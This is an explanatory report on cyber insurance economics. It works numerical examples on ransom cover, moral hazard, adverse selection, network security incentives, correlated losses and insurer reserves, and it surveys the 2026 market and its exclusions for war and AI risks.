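In the earlier models, a backup helps only its owner. Ransomware changes this, because a victim that can restore its files and refuses to pay also deprives criminals of income. An insurer that requires backups could therefore do some good for firms it does not cover. It would need to test them, though, since in the Dutch sample backups failed completely for 78 of the 287 victims that had them. Storing copies off site does not guarantee success. Meurs and colleagues cite an industry study in which offsite backups failed more often than cloud backups. (The figures they print as failure rates, 55 percent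 for offsite and 80 percent for cloud, make sense only as success rates.)

### How ransom cover could fund further attacks

If cover really causes the 2.8 multiplier, it affects uninsured organisations too. Suppose a fifth of victims are insured, as in the Dutch sample, and they pay as often as similar uninsured victims but 2.8 times as much. Criminals then earn 36 percent more per attack than they would if nobody had insurance. How many more attacks this causes depends on how easily criminals can expand, which the Dutch data cannot show.

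Breig, Mezzetti and Vakhitova (2024), in *Pre-Analysis Plan for Insurance Sophistication and the Threat of Attack*, designed a laboratory experiment that could isolate the effect of insurance on ransom demands. In each round, one player is the attacker and two are possible targets. Each target has a random budget between $1 and $24 and data worth $36 to it. The attacker chooses a ransom without knowing the target's budget or whether it bought cover. A victim that can't afford the ransom loses its data, and the attacker gets only $6.

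Insurance is available to a random half of the groups in each round, which removes the selection problem. Some participants can buy generous cover, which raises a victim's budget to $36, and others can buy limited cover, which raises it to $18. The table shows what happens if everyone who can afford cover buys it, every victim that can afford the ransom pays it, and attackers choose the most profitable demand.

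| Cover available | Who can buy it | Ransom demanded | Victims that pay | Attacker's average income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nobody | $15 | 42% | $9.75 |
| Generous | Targets with $18 or more | $36 | 29% | $14.75 |
| Limited | Targets with $9 to $17 | $18 | 67% | $14.00 |

Generous cover leads attackers to pursue the few wealthy victims, so fewer victims recover their data and those that recover it gain nothing. Limited cover helps poorer victims to pay a moderate ransom, and most of them recover their data. Victims are much better off with limited cover, but both kinds raise the attacker's income by more than 40 percent. Recommending limited cover based only on its effect on victims would overlook the danger that this extra income poses to everyone else.

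The experiment holds the number of attackers fixed, so it could test the effect on demands but not whether higher income leads to more attacks. Its attackers also know less than real ones, who may find the policy on the victim's server. Breig and colleagues planned to recruit 160 to 180 people for 25 rounds each.

An insurer does not pay for attacks on other insurers' customers. Suppose a ransom of $300,000 would save it a $500,000 bill for restoring a customer's systems and replacing lost income. Paying the ransom is cheaper for the insurer and no worse for the customer, but the money goes to people who will attack someone else. Meurs and colleagues therefore doubt that insurers' financial incentives lead them to keep ransom payments low.

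A ban on ransom cover might do little if the victim could use other insurance money to pay. In their later paper, Meurs and colleagues prefer contracts with higher limits for lost income than for ransoms, or a rule that the victim bears part of any ransom. In the example above, a customer bearing 20 percent of the ransom would lose $60,000 by paying and nothing by restoring its systems, so it would have a reason to restore if the policy let it choose. The insurer would pay $500,000 instead of $240,000 and would have to raise its premiums to match. Competing insurers have little reason to adopt such a term on their own.

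### Designs that could show what cover causes

Researchers could learn much more from a trial that randomly assigns offers of cover. Mol, Botzen and Blasch (2020), in *Behavioral motivations for self-insurance under different disaster risk insurance schemes*, did something close to this for floods. They had 2,111 Dutch homeowners in floodplains play an investment game under different insurance schemes, compulsory or voluntary, with or without a premium discount, and compared how much each group invested.

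A government could offer a random half of several thousand small firms without cyber insurance a large subsidy towards a policy. Researchers would then compare all the firms that received the offer, including those that turned it down, with all the firms that did not. Comparing only the buyers would bring back the selection problem.

If such a trial counted breaches, it would need about 3,200 firms in each half to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the yearly breach rate from 10 to 8 percent. If only a third of the firms accepted the offer, the difference between the halves would shrink and the trial would need about 31,000 firms in each half. It would be more practical to measure patching, login protection and working backups directly. Someone other than the insurer would have to inspect both halves, because insurers hold few records on firms they do not cover.

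A trial that assigned offers firm by firm would also miss the effect on neighbours. If an insured supplier became careless, its uninsured customers in the other half would suffer too, so comparing the halves would understate the harm. Researchers could instead assign offers to whole clusters of connected firms, such as a manufacturer and its suppliers, and compare uninsured firms in clusters with many policies with those in clusters with few.

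A cheaper alternative is to use insurers' own rules. If an insurer accepts only applicants above a fixed security score, firms just above and just below the line should be nearly alike except for their cover. Comparing their controls a year or two later would give an estimate of the effect of cover for firms near the line, unless applicants had learned to push their scores over it. The method that Gandal and colleagues used could also work, but it needs something that leads firms to buy cover and affects their security in no other way. Contracts that oblige suppliers to insure may not meet this condition, because a customer that demands insurance may well demand better controls in the same contract.

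Researchers could also follow firms for some years before and after they first buy cover, alongside similar firms that never do. This would remove the effect of lasting differences between the groups, such as size or industry, but not the effect of timing, since a firm may buy cover just after a breach, when it is also improving its security. The study would have to begin well before the application, because some firms improve their controls to qualify for a policy. Otherwise researchers would mistake the improved controls for the firm's normal level of protection and count any later slackening as the whole effect of insurance.

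## When customers differ: who gains, who pays and who should be targeted

A trial could show whether cover makes the average firm more careful, but people could still disagree about whether insurance does any good, because some researchers judge it by the number of breaches and others by how well off customers are. In *Competitive Cyber-Insurance and Internet Security*, Shetty, Schwartz and colleagues present a model in which insurance reduces security but leaves users better off, so critics and supporters can both cite it. Average results also don't show that the customers who gain are often not the ones who pay.

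### Security and welfare in four combinations

Suppose 100 dental practices share a booking system. A breach costs a practice 100, and the risk premium for a chance x of a breach is 25x(1 − x), as before. Software updates cost a practice 4.5 a year. A practice that skips them raises its own chance of a breach by 4 percentage points and adds 2 points in total to the other practices' chances. Each practice has a 10 percent chance of a breach if everyone updates and a 16 percent chance if nobody does.

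Without insurance, every practice updates because updating saves it 4 in expected losses and 0.76 in risk premium. The table compares four other arrangements with this case.

| Arrangement | Chance of a breach | Total cost per practice | Security | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | 10% | 16.75 | | |
| One compulsory insurer that requires updates and a second login step | 4% | 15.50 | Up | Up |
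| Competing insurers, running costs of 0.5 per policy | 16% | 16.50 | Down | Up |
| Competing insurers, running costs of 2 per policy | 16% | 18.00 | Down | Down |
| No insurance, but a rule that requires round-the-clock monitoring | 1% | 20.75 | Up | Down |

The second login step costs 5. It lowers a practice's own chance of a breach by 3 percentage points and the other practices' chances by 3 points in total, so no practice buys it on its own, but all gain if all have it. The compulsory insurer can require it and still save money after running costs of 2. Adding monitoring to the updates costs another 15 and prevents too few losses to justify the expense.

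Under competition, a fully insured practice saves only 4 by updating, so it stops. With running costs of 0.5, the certainty of full cover is worth slightly more to the practices than the extra breaches cost them. With running costs of 2, the certainty is worth less than the extra breaches cost, yet every practice still buys a policy. While the others are updating, a practice pays 16 for cover without updates, which is less than the 16.75 it would otherwise bear. Once every practice has bought cover and stopped updating, the price is 18, but a practice that cancelled its policy would bear at least 19.14.

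The answer also depends on whether certainty counts as a benefit. According to Shetty's *Design of Network Architectures* (2010), when insurers cannot see how well users protect themselves, users may gain from cover while total costs to society rise. The same can happen when insurers can see protection, as with the dental practices. With insurers' running costs of 0.5, total spending on updates, breaches and those running costs rises from 14.5 to 16.5 per practice. The practices still gain, because they no longer bear a risk premium of 2.25.

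A dentist who owns the practice gets the whole benefit of that certainty, but in a large company it is less clear who benefits. In *Cyberinsurance and Public Policy*, Massacci and colleagues recall the classical argument that a firm should not buy liability insurance if its shareholders also own shares in many other firms, since one firm's bad year hardly matters to them. They answer that companies buy a great deal of it anyway, which suggests that managers make risk-averse decisions. If so, some of the measured gain from cyber insurance may go to managers, while the shareholders pay the running costs.

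### Spending too much on protection

Better security is a poor measure of success when protection only moves an attack to somebody else. Grossklags and colleagues studied the weakest-target game, where the attacker hits the least protected agent. In the version where the attack always succeeds, agents spend more on protection than a planner would want.

The size of the waste follows from their formulas. Suppose there are ten identical agents, each with an expected loss of 100, and that backups cost 60 and full protection costs 80. In equilibrium each agent is indifferent among the options it sometimes uses. One of these is to buy only backups, so each agent's expected total cost is 60, or 600 for the group. Of each agent's 60, about 51 goes on protection, 3 on backups and 6 on average losses from attacks.

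The planner would have one agent buy backups and leave itself open to attack, while the other nine protect themselves just enough to be less attractive targets. This costs the group slightly more than 60, and the attacker hits one agent. In the unplanned equilibrium, the ten agents spend 510 on protection, and the attacker hits slightly more than one agent on average, because agents that rely on backups may tie as the least protected. The 510 therefore does not make the network more secure.

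The agent that stays open bears a cost of 60, the same as it would without the plan, so the plan makes nobody worse off. But that agent could avoid the attack by spending a tiny amount on protection, so the other nine would have to compensate it or hold it to the agreement. Grossklags and colleagues suggest using a honeypot instead, a decoy computer built to attract intruders. It draws attacks away from valuable machines, little is lost when an attack on it succeeds, and it can give early warning of new attack methods.

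In the version where protection can stop the attack, full protection is sometimes the better plan. With ten agents and backups costing 60, the planner would choose full protection only if it cost less than 6 per agent. Without a planner, the agents may all protect at any cost up to 60 each. If all ten protected at 30 each, they would spend 300 to do what one agent's backups could do for 60.

Real attackers rarely go only for the weakest target, and a worm that hits everyone calls for the opposite advice. But over-protection can occur under other kinds of attack too. *Strategic Investment in Protection in Networked Systems* (Leduc and Momot, 2017) reports that Acemoglu and colleagues found both too much and too little investment possible, under random as well as targeted attacks. An insurer's discount for protection does harm where agents already invest too much. If the discount moves an attack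 from the insurer's own customer to a rival's, the insurer profits and the network gains nothing.

### One price for safe and risky customers

In Shetty's model, users are identical, and the insurance market can disappear because insurers cannot observe how users protect themselves. When customers differ, adverse selection can also make a market disappear, even if nobody's behaviour changes.

Suppose half the firms have a 5 percent chance of losing 100 and the other half have a 25 percent chance. Each firm knows which kind it is, but the insurer knows only the proportions.

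| | Safe firm | Risky firm |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 5 | 25 |
| Risk premium | 1.19 | 4.69 |
| Most it would pay for full cover | 6.19 | 29.69 |

If every firm bought cover, the insurer would have to charge 15 to break even. Safe firms will pay at most 6.19, so they leave and the price rises to 25. Risky firms then pay exactly their expected loss and are fully insured. Safe firms go uninsured, and each is 1.19 worse off than if the insurer could tell the two kinds apart and charge safe firms 5.

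The pool is stable only if at least about 94 percent of firms are safe. With 95 percent, the price is 6, so each safe firm pays 1 more than its expected loss and each risky firm pays 19 less.

A rival insurer could break up even that pool by offering to cover only 16 percent of the loss, at a price of 0.80. A safe firm that took this policy would bear 5.84 in all, less than the 6 it pays in the pool, while a risky firm would still prefer full cover at 6. The safe firms would leave and the pool would collapse. The small policy separates the two types because a firm that expects many breaches does not want to bear 84 percent of each loss. But safe firms can show that they are safe only by going largely uninsured. As with other limits on cover, this works only if firms cannot buy more cover elsewhere.

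It is hard to say how much of this happens in cyber insurance. Many small firms do not know they have an exposed server until an insurer's scan finds it, so the insurer may know more than they do. It can then accept only the safe applicants, which leaves the risky firms without cover instead of the safe ones.

### Persuading a few to move the rest

Differences can also help a network. Heal and Kunreuther show that when agents differ, persuading a few to protect themselves can lead all the others to follow. They call such a group a critical coalition, and call it minimal if no smaller part of it would have the same effect.

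Their computer model works as it did for identical machines, except that each machine now has its own risks and costs. Let p_i be the chance that agent i is infected directly and r_j the chance that agent j is infected and passes it on. Agent i protects itself if its cost is below

p_i · L · (the product of 1 − r_j over all other unprotected agents).

The product is the chance that no other agent infects a given agent first. When agent j starts to protect itself, its term drops out of the product, and everyone else's limit rises by a factor of 1/(1 − r_j). An agent with r = 0.5 doubles the others' limits, while one with r = 0.1 raises them by only 11 percent. So the smallest coalition, if there is one, always consists of the agents with the highest r.

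Heal and Kunreuther give an example with three machines, in which an infection causes a loss of 1,000. Two of the machines each have a 10 percent chance of catching a virus and spreading it, and the third has a 50 percent chance. Protecting either of the first two costs 85. When no machine is protected, protection is worth only 45 to each of their owners, so neither buys it. If the third machine is protected, that value rises to 90 and both owners buy protection.

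Finding these agents requires knowing how much infection each one passes on and how far its cost exceeds its limit. Heal and Kunreuther rank agents only by the infection they pass on, which gives the smallest coalition but not necessarily the cheapest to persuade. They leave the third machine's cost open. Suppose it is 490 and all of the machine's infections spread. Its limit is 405 while the others are unprotected, so it needs a subsidy of just over 85. The other two would need just over 40 each, or just over 80 together. Once they protect, the third machine's limit rises to 500 and it follows without a subsidy. Either way, the payments can stop afterwards because all three find protection worth its cost.

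Agents may also follow one at a time, which is called cascading. If protection costs one of the small spreaders 85 and the other 95, the third machine's move brings in the one at 85. The remaining limit then rises from 90 to 100, and the one at 95 joins. (Heal and Kunreuther give the order the other way round, which does not fit their own limits.)

An agent will stay unprotected whatever the others do if protection costs it more than its own expected direct loss. Such an agent has to be inside the coalition, and somebody has to keep paying it. The ranking also fails when an agent endangers some neighbours more than others, as an airline does when it transfers most of its bags to one partner. Heal and Kunreuther say there is no easy way to find the key agents in that case, but they cite work by Kearns and Ortiz that used a computer to find small critical coalitions in data on 49 large airlines.

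The data would be harder to get for firms. An insurer could search its claims for breaches that started at another company, but such breaches are often hard to trace, which is also a problem for liability rules. A regulator or trade association might do better by asking companies which suppliers can log in to their systems.

Tipping also doesn't guarantee a better result. Heal and Kunreuther argue that tipping is easier when attackers move on to unprotected targets, because each agent that protects itself makes the remaining ones more likely victims. Suppose ten shops share ten break-in attempts a year. Each attempt succeeds 10 percent of the time, a breach costs $20,000, and protection costs $3,000 a year. When no shop is protected, protection would save a shop an average of $2,000 a year, so nobody buys it. If an insurer persuades four shops to buy it, the other six face more attempts each.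 Protection would now save each of them about $3,200, so they all buy it too. The shops then spend $30,000 a year to avoid losses that averaged $20,000 a year in total. If nine shops were protected and the tenth was not, the average chance of a breach across the ten shops would fall only from 10 to 6.5 percent.

### What an agent's position changes

Yang and Lui found that well-connected agents sometimes protect themselves more than others do and sometimes less. Leduc and Momot attribute the difference to which attacks the protection stops. Their agents know how many neighbours they have but not who those neighbours are. If a measure stops infections from every source, as antivirus software roughly does, agents with many connections buy it and the others free-ride. If it stops only direct attacks, as a second login step does, agents with few connections buy it, and those with many connections,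 who could infect the most others, do not.

Suppose that a firm has a 10 percent chance of a direct breach, that each neighbour infects it with a 10 percent chance, and that it can lose 100 only once. A measure that stops everything, such as antivirus software in this example, is worth 27 to a firm with two neighbours and 89 to a hub with twenty. A measure that stops only direct attacks, such as a second login step, is worth 8.1 to the smaller firm and 1.2 to the hub, because the hub will probably be infected by a neighbour anyway. An insurer with a limited budget for discounts should therefore spend it on second login steps at hubs, since hubs will buy antivirus software without help.

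La finds that an agent with a given number of links gets safer when the network becomes more connected, because its neighbours now have more links, expect more attacks and protect themselves better. The agent responds by spending less on its own protection. Agents with many links give up on protection in models where an agent can lose only once, but they have no reason to in La's model, because every successful attack costs money.

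The table applies La's formulas to two networks. In one, every agent has two links. In the other, one agent in eleven is a hub with twenty links and the rest have two, so half of all neighbours are hubs. An infection costs 10. An agent that spends a on protection succumbs to an attack with probability (1 + a)^(−1.5). It faces 0.7 direct attacks, plus 30ρ^1.1 attacks from each neighbour, where ρ is the chance that a typical neighbour succumbs to an attack.

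| | No hubs | With hubs: agents with 2 links | With hubs: the hubs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks from each neighbour | 1.88 | 1.37 | 1.37 |
| Spending on protection | 4.4 | 3.8 | 10.2 |
| Average number of infections | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| Total cost | 7.9 | 7.1 | 17.7 |

Ordinary agents gain from being connected to hubs, and the hubs pay for it. Across the whole network, the average number of infections is still 0.36, and the average cost is slightly higher, at 8.0. La also warns that local improvements can hide a worse outcome for the network as a whole. In earlier work, La found that a single infection is more likely to spread to a large part of a network when the network is more connected.

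### Choosing protection and cover together

*Cybersecurity Investments and Cyber Insurance Purchases in a Non-cooperative Game* (Boonen, Feng and Tong, 2025) models firms in a network that choose how well to protect themselves and how much of a loss to insure. An attacker picks one firm at random. A firm with protection level q resists an infection with probability q, and a firm that succumbs exposes all its neighbours. The price of cover does not depend on protection. The numerical work uses five identical firms that lose everything in a breach, with the price of full cover expressed as a share of that loss.

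If all five firms are linked to one another, the equilibrium is as follows. (The chance of a breach follows from their formula.)

| Price of full cover | Share of the loss insured | Protection level | Chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 0.4 | 82% | 0.05 | 91% |
| 0.5 | 21% | 0.24 | 62% |
| 0.6 | None | 0.30 | 53% |

Cheap insurance cover nearly doubles the chance of a breach. More protection goes with less cover, so economists would usually call the two substitutes, although Boonen and colleagues call them complements.

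Insurers could not keep offering cover at these prices without a subsidy. At each price where firms buy cover, a breach is much more likely than the price implies, so the insurer expects to lose money on every policy. This follows from the example's assumption that a firm buys cover only if it costs less than the expected payout. The figures are therefore weak evidence about whether insurance priced to cover its costs would do the same damage.

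Boonen and colleagues then calculated the equilibrium for all 1,024 ways of linking five firms and averaged the results by the number of links a firm has.

| Links | Insured at price 0.4 | Protection at price 0.4 | Insured at price 0.6 | Protection at price 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0.053 | None | 0.053 |
| 1 | 63% | 0.048 | 3% | 0.158 |
| 2 | 78% | 0.033 | 13% | 0.158 |
| 3 | 84% | 0.025 | 16% | 0.159 |
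| 4 | 88% | 0.019 | 21% | 0.154 |

At the lower price, firms with more links insure more and protect less, so insurance weakens protection most where an infection can spread furthest. At the higher price, connected firms protect about three times as much as isolated ones, almost regardless of how many links they have. Cheap insurance reverses the pattern that Leduc and Momot would predict for this kind of protection, in which better-connected firms protect more.

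In a star network, with one central firm linked to four others, an insurer can affect all five by changing one price. When the centre and the outer firms all face a price of 0.5, the centre insures 66 percent of its loss and the outer firms insure 89 percent of theirs. Raising only the centre's price to 0.8 cuts its cover to 11 percent and raises its protection from 0.024 to 0.085. The outer firms' price is unchanged, but they also raise their protection, from 0.007 to 0.030, and cut their cover to 58 percent. A safer centre makes cover less valuable to them, and with less cover they have more reason to protect. Each firm's chance of a breach falls only from about 97 to 89 percent, while the centre gives up most of its insurance.

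### Who bears the cost

Refusing cover to unprotected firms hurts small ones most, because many security controls cost about the same regardless of firm size. A service that costs $20,000 a year takes 0.02 percent of a $100 million annual revenue and 4 percent of a $500,000 one. If the small firm cannot afford the service, refusing it cover does not make the network safer. The firm stays unprotected and uninsured, and may have no money to compensate a customer it infects.

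When insurers charge everyone the same price, firms that already protect themselves subsidise those that don't. In the pool with 95 percent safe firms, suppose that the safe firms are safe because each spends 10 a year on security. Each also pays 1 more in premiums towards the claims of firms that spend nothing. The safe firms' spending makes the network safer for their neighbours too, who pay nothing for that benefit. A discount that matched the safe firms' lower risk would end the subsidy through the premium, but their neighbours would still get the safer network for free.

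Large providers can end up protecting everyone else. In the example with three machines, each expects to lose 595 if none is protected. If all are protected, the third machine pays 490 of the 660 that protection costs and ends up 105 better off, while each of the other two gains 510. La's remedy would charge agents more the more links they have. With the formulas above, each agent would pay 1.1 times its losses from attacks through its neighbours, or about 8.0 for a hub and 2.8 for an agent with two links before anyone changed their behaviour. The charge falls on the victims of attacks, but in La's model the agents that suffer the most attacks from neighbours can also pass on the most. It would make hubs protect themselves better, but it would also raise costs for the agents that already pay the most, unless the government returned the money.

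The customers could pay instead, either directly or through insurance that covers them together with the provider. The owners of the two small machines could pay 43 each to give the third owner the 85 needed, and both would still be far better off. But each would also gain if the other paid the whole sum, and a cloud company has thousands of customers who can all wait for someone else to pay.

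## Losses that strike many customers at once

An insurer that covers a cloud company's customers has a reason to keep the company safe, but if the company fails, the insurer has to pay all of those customers in the same week. It must therefore hold money it will probably never need, and its customers pay for this through their premiums. If premiums rise above what customers will pay, the insurer loses its influence over their protection.

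### A thousand policies

Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 2 percent chance a year of losing $1 million. An insurer that covers them all expects to pay $20 million a year, and it wants enough money to pay every claim in at least 999 years out of 1,000.

If the losses are independent, the insurer has to be ready for 35 claims, so it needs $15 million in reserve on top of the $20 million it expects to pay. Suppose instead that all the firms run on one provider and lose money only when that provider fails, which also has a 2 percent chance a year. The insurer then pays nothing in 98 years out of 100 and $1 billion in each of the other two. It still expects to pay $20 million a year, but it needs a reserve of $980 million.

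Insuring more firms lowers the reserve needed per policy only if the firms are independent. With 10,000 independent firms, the reserve falls from $15,000 to about $4,500 per policy. If the firms all share one provider, it stays at $980,000 per policy however many sign up.

If investors want a return of 10 percent a year for putting the reserve at risk, the premium rises from its fair level of $20,000 to $21,500 when losses are independent and to $118,000 when they coincide. By the risk premium formula used so far, a firm would pay at most $24,900 for this cover, so it would buy only when losses are independent.

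A company with other business can carry the shared risk more cheaply. It might already hold $1 billion against a hurricane with a 2 percent yearly chance. The hurricane and the provider's failure will coincide in only 0.04 percent of years, so the same $1 billion can cover both risks by the 999-in-1,000 standard. But that standard, which actuaries call Value at Risk, ignores the size of the shortfall when the reserve runs out. *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* also discusses Average Value at Risk, which averages the losses in the worst years. By that measure the company needs $1.4 billion, so the cyber policies add $400 million to its reserve.

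### How losses come to coincide

*Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance*, by Kerstin Awiszus and five co-authors, divides cyber risks into idiosyncratic, systematic and systemic ones. Idiosyncratic risks, such as an employee deleting a database by mistake, affect policyholders independently, so an insurer can pool them in the ordinary way.

Systematic risks come from something that many firms share, such as software, a server or an industry. Examples are a cloud outage and a newly discovered flaw in a popular program. The model for such risks treats the claim rate as random and shared by all customers. Suppose the 1,000 firms normally have a 1 percent chance of a breach, but in one year out of ten, criminals find a flaw in software that all the firms use and the chance rises to 11 percent. The average is still 2 percent, but the insurer needs about $114 million in reserve, nearly eight times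 as much as for independent losses.

Systemic risks come from contagion, such as a worm or a malicious update from a supplier, or from attackers and defenders responding to one another. Prompt patching protects a firm against a worm or a software flaw, but not against an outage at its cloud provider.

Property insurers limit their losses from a single event by capping the number of houses they cover on one coast. Cyber insurers cannot rely on location in the same way, because firms on different continents may depend on the same server.

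### Estimating the danger from a sample

An insurer knows its own customers but not the rest of the network, from which breaches may spread to them. Laszka, Johnson and colleagues, in *Estimating Systematic Risk in Real-World Networks*, tested how misleading that limited view is. They simulated attacks on a network of business links between about 41,000 autonomous systems, which are roughly equivalent to internet providers, and on a network of friendships among 1.2 million Facebook users. Each member had a 0.5 percent chance of a direct breach, which could spread to each neighbour with a probability of 10 percent but no further.

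| Number of breached members | Internet providers | Facebook users |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 319 | 34,149 |
| Reserve above the average, if breaches were independent | 56 | 563 |
| Reserve above the average, in the simulation | 421 | 2,265 |

The reserves are again set to be sufficient 999 times in 1,000. If an insurer of the Facebook network wrongly assumed that its customers' losses were independent, it would run out of money 30.6 percent of the time, according to the paper. However, the standard deviation the paper reports implies about 22 percent.

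For a random sample of n customers, the variance in the number of breaches is

A·C·n² + C(1 − C)·n,

where C is the average chance of a breach and A measures how strongly the network ties breaches together. The second term is what independent breaches would produce. Among the internet providers, C is 0.0077 and A is 0.000322. With 100 customers, the network term adds only about 3 percent to the variance, which nobody could detect in claims records. The two terms are equal at about 3,000 customers, and for the whole network the first is 13 times the second. A small insurer's claims can therefore look independent when a large insurer's are not.

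Laszka and colleagues propose estimating A and C from samples of different sizes and then using the formula for larger groups. This works in a simulation, where they can repeat the attack until the averages settle, but a real insurer sees only one outcome a year, and the network will have changed by the next. The one-step rule also leaves out worms that spread more than one step, so the reserves in the table are probably too low for the worst events.

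One recommendation is for insurers to choose customers as randomly as possible, for example by spreading them across countries. This conflicts with insuring a provider together with its customers, which gives the insurer a reason to pay for the provider's protection. The cheapest group of customers to insure is one whose members hardly affect each other, but such a group also gives the insurer the least reason to consider how a customer's security affects its neighbours.

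### What capital costs do to protection

Most firms face both kinds of loss. Suppose each of the 1,000 firms has a 1.5 percent chance of its own breach, and their shared provider has a 0.5 percent chance of failing. Either event costs a firm $1 million. The last column of the table includes the losses the firm still bears and its dislike of uncertainty.

| Policy | Insurer's reserve | Premium | Firm's total cost |
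|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | $24,900 |
| Covers both events in full | $998 million | $119,800 | $119,800 |
| Pays at most $100,000 for a provider failure | $102 million | $25,800 | $31,300 |
| Excludes provider failures | $13 million | $16,300 | $22,500 |

Provider failures account for only a quarter of the expected loss but nearly all of the reserve. Of the three policies, only the one that excludes these failures is worth buying, and its customers bear the full loss from the largest event.

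Cover is now worth about $2,400 a year to each firm, compared with $3,400 when all losses were independent. This value limits the security the insurer can require, because a firm will not accept a requirement that costs it more. The limit would be higher for a firm that a $1 million loss would bankrupt, since it would value cover far more than the formula implies.

Exclusions also preserve firms' incentive to self-insure. Suppose a firm could keep a spare system with a second provider, which would cut its loss in an outage from $1 million to $200,000. The spare system is worth about $5,200 a year to a firm whose policy excludes outages, but nothing to a firm with full cover at a flat price. Exclusions do not, however, make the main provider any safer.

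### Prices and capacity in late 2026

Cyber insurance prices have been falling for years, whereas cover would be expensive if reserves cost as much as in these examples. Hemenway (2026), in *Global Commercial Insurance Rates Drop 5% in Q3; Signs of Stabilization*, reports data from the broker Marsh that show cyber rates fell 4 percent worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, the 13th quarterly fall in a row. American rates were flat. Across commercial insurance, buyers were also getting higher limits and lower deductibles.

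The rating agency S&P forecasts roughly stable global cyber insurance premiums in 2026, followed by growth of up to 5 percent in 2027 and 5 to 10 percent in 2028, according to *Cyber Insurance Prices Stabilize (for the Most Part)* (Howard, 2026). It says American rates may rise in late 2027 and warns that price cuts in Europe are eroding insurers' margins.

Munich Re estimates that global cyber insurance premiums passed $16 billion in 2025 (Risk & Insurance, *Global Cyber Insurance Market Holds Stable Outlook Despite Softening Rates*, 2026) and projects that they will exceed $30 billion by 2030 (Recamara, *Cyber premiums are falling as AI attacks accelerate*, 2026). Even at the top of S&P's forecast range, premiums would reach only about $18.5 billion in 2028 and would then have to grow by 27 percent a year to meet Munich Re's projection.

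The agencies also disagree about the American market. Fitch found that premiums grew by nearly 11 percent in 2025, whereas *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (Hemenway, 2026) reports that AM Best found no growth. The two agencies presumably count different sets of policies. AM Best also found that more claims from third parties were raising insurers' losses.

Reinsurers, which insure insurers, are the main reason cover remains cheap. Insurers passed about 44 percent of their cyber premiums to reinsurers in 2024 (Jain, 2025, *Pressures for cyber re/insurers in mature markets*). A reinsurer that also covers hurricanes and earthquakes can use one reserve for several dangers, as in the $1 billion example. Insurers can also sell securities whose investors lose money if a cyber catastrophe happens, but ample reinsurance has kept the market for these securities small (Willard, 2026, *Cyber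 ILS primed for future growth if traditional capacity constraints emerge*).

A shortage of capital does not explain why insurers have so little influence on protection in 2026. Investors seem willing to carry the risk at a low price, at least while policies cap the largest losses. After a very large event, reinsurers may raise prices or withdraw.

### War, infrastructure and AI

Many cyber policies exclude failures of the power grid, the telephone network or the internet's main links, because such a failure could hit every customer at once.

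It is hard to define when a cyberattack counts as war. The NotPetya malware of 2017, which Western governments attributed to Russia, spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. The drug maker Merck claimed $1.4 billion under its property policies, and in 2023 an American appeals court ruled that their war exclusion did not apply. Since March 2023, the Lloyd's of London market has required its stand-alone cyber policies to exclude some state-backed attacks, including those that seriously impair a country's ability to function. A customer can seldom prove who attacked it, so it may not know whether it is covered until long after the breach.

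The newest exclusions concern AI, and mostly cover harm from a customer's own use of it rather than break-ins by criminals who use it. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) counts more than 60 American property and casualty insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and cites a report that state regulators had approved over 80 percent of such requests.

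Approval does not show that insurers use the exclusions. Sasha Romanosky, who also studied cyber price filings, and Celine Robinson examined the AI filings for the research institute RAND in *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026). According to Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, they had no data on how many insurers had adopted the standard exclusions that became available in January 2026. They found three positions:

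- Some insurers exclude AI losses. Berkley's clause for specialty policies reaches as far as a company's public statements about its AI.
- Others cover them explicitly. Coalition, for example, covers AI-related security failures and payment fraud that uses deepfakes.
- Most policies do not mention AI, so a customer may have cover but is also more likely to end up in a dispute.

Marsh's chief executive, John Doyle, has warned that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

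RAND also describes how AI could make losses coincide. One attack could work against many AI systems, or a model that thousands of firms depend on could fail. A court ruling could also make a common practice unlawful overnight, which no security control would prevent. Where insurers do sell explicit AI cover, CSIS puts the highest limits at $25 million to $50 million per customer. Anthropic warns in its stock market filing that losses from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can pay, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

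### Attacks that use AI

The rating agency Moody's found that AI had so far amplified existing techniques, such as phishing and adaptive malware, rather than creating new kinds of attack. Recamara recounts that Moody's also found that attackers can scan for weaknesses at machine speed, which cuts the time an attack takes from weeks to hours. The finding about existing techniques may soon be out of date, because AI systems are improving quickly and Moody's sees "early indications of autonomous attacks".

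The speed of attacks matters to insurers because faster attacks cause more losses at the same time. Suppose 1,000 firms patch a new flaw at a steady pace over 30 days. Criminals who need 15 days to exploit it will find 500 firms still unpatched, while those who need a few hours will find nearly all 1,000. The faster attack produces almost twice as many possible claims, even though the firms patch at the same pace.

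AI-assisted fraud is easier to insure than losses that strike many customers at once. Underhill reports that Coalition expects email and payment fraud to become more frequent. These losses mostly strike one firm at a time, so an insurer can pool them and raise premiums as they become more frequent.

### Should governments pay for the worst events?

A government backstop is a promise to pay insured losses above some threshold. The United States has had one for terrorism since 2002, and in its 2023 National Cybersecurity Strategy the government said it would explore one for cyber catastrophes. CSIS wants Congress to prepare one in stages for AI losses, modeled on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Under that law, nuclear operators first buy private insurance and then share larger losses among themselves.

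The main argument for a government backstop is that a government can borrow after a disaster and so needs no reserve beforehand. In the example with a shared provider, suppose the government pays everything above $20 million per provider failure. The insurer's reserve for full cover falls from $998 million to about $23 million, and its premium falls to $17,400. If the government charged a fair price of $4,900 for its share, each firm would pay $22,300 in total, slightly less than the $22,500 it bears when its policy excludes provider failures. If the government charged nothing, firms would save much more, but taxpayers would bear the cost of the government's share.

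The small gain disappears once firms can choose whether to buy a spare system. Suppose one costs $3,000 a year. With the exclusion, every firm buys one, which lowers each firm's total cost to about $20,400 and the loss from a provider failure to $200 million. With full cover at a flat price, no firm buys one, and the loss is $1 billion. The backstop would therefore make the loss five times as large and, at a fair price, leave firms worse off.

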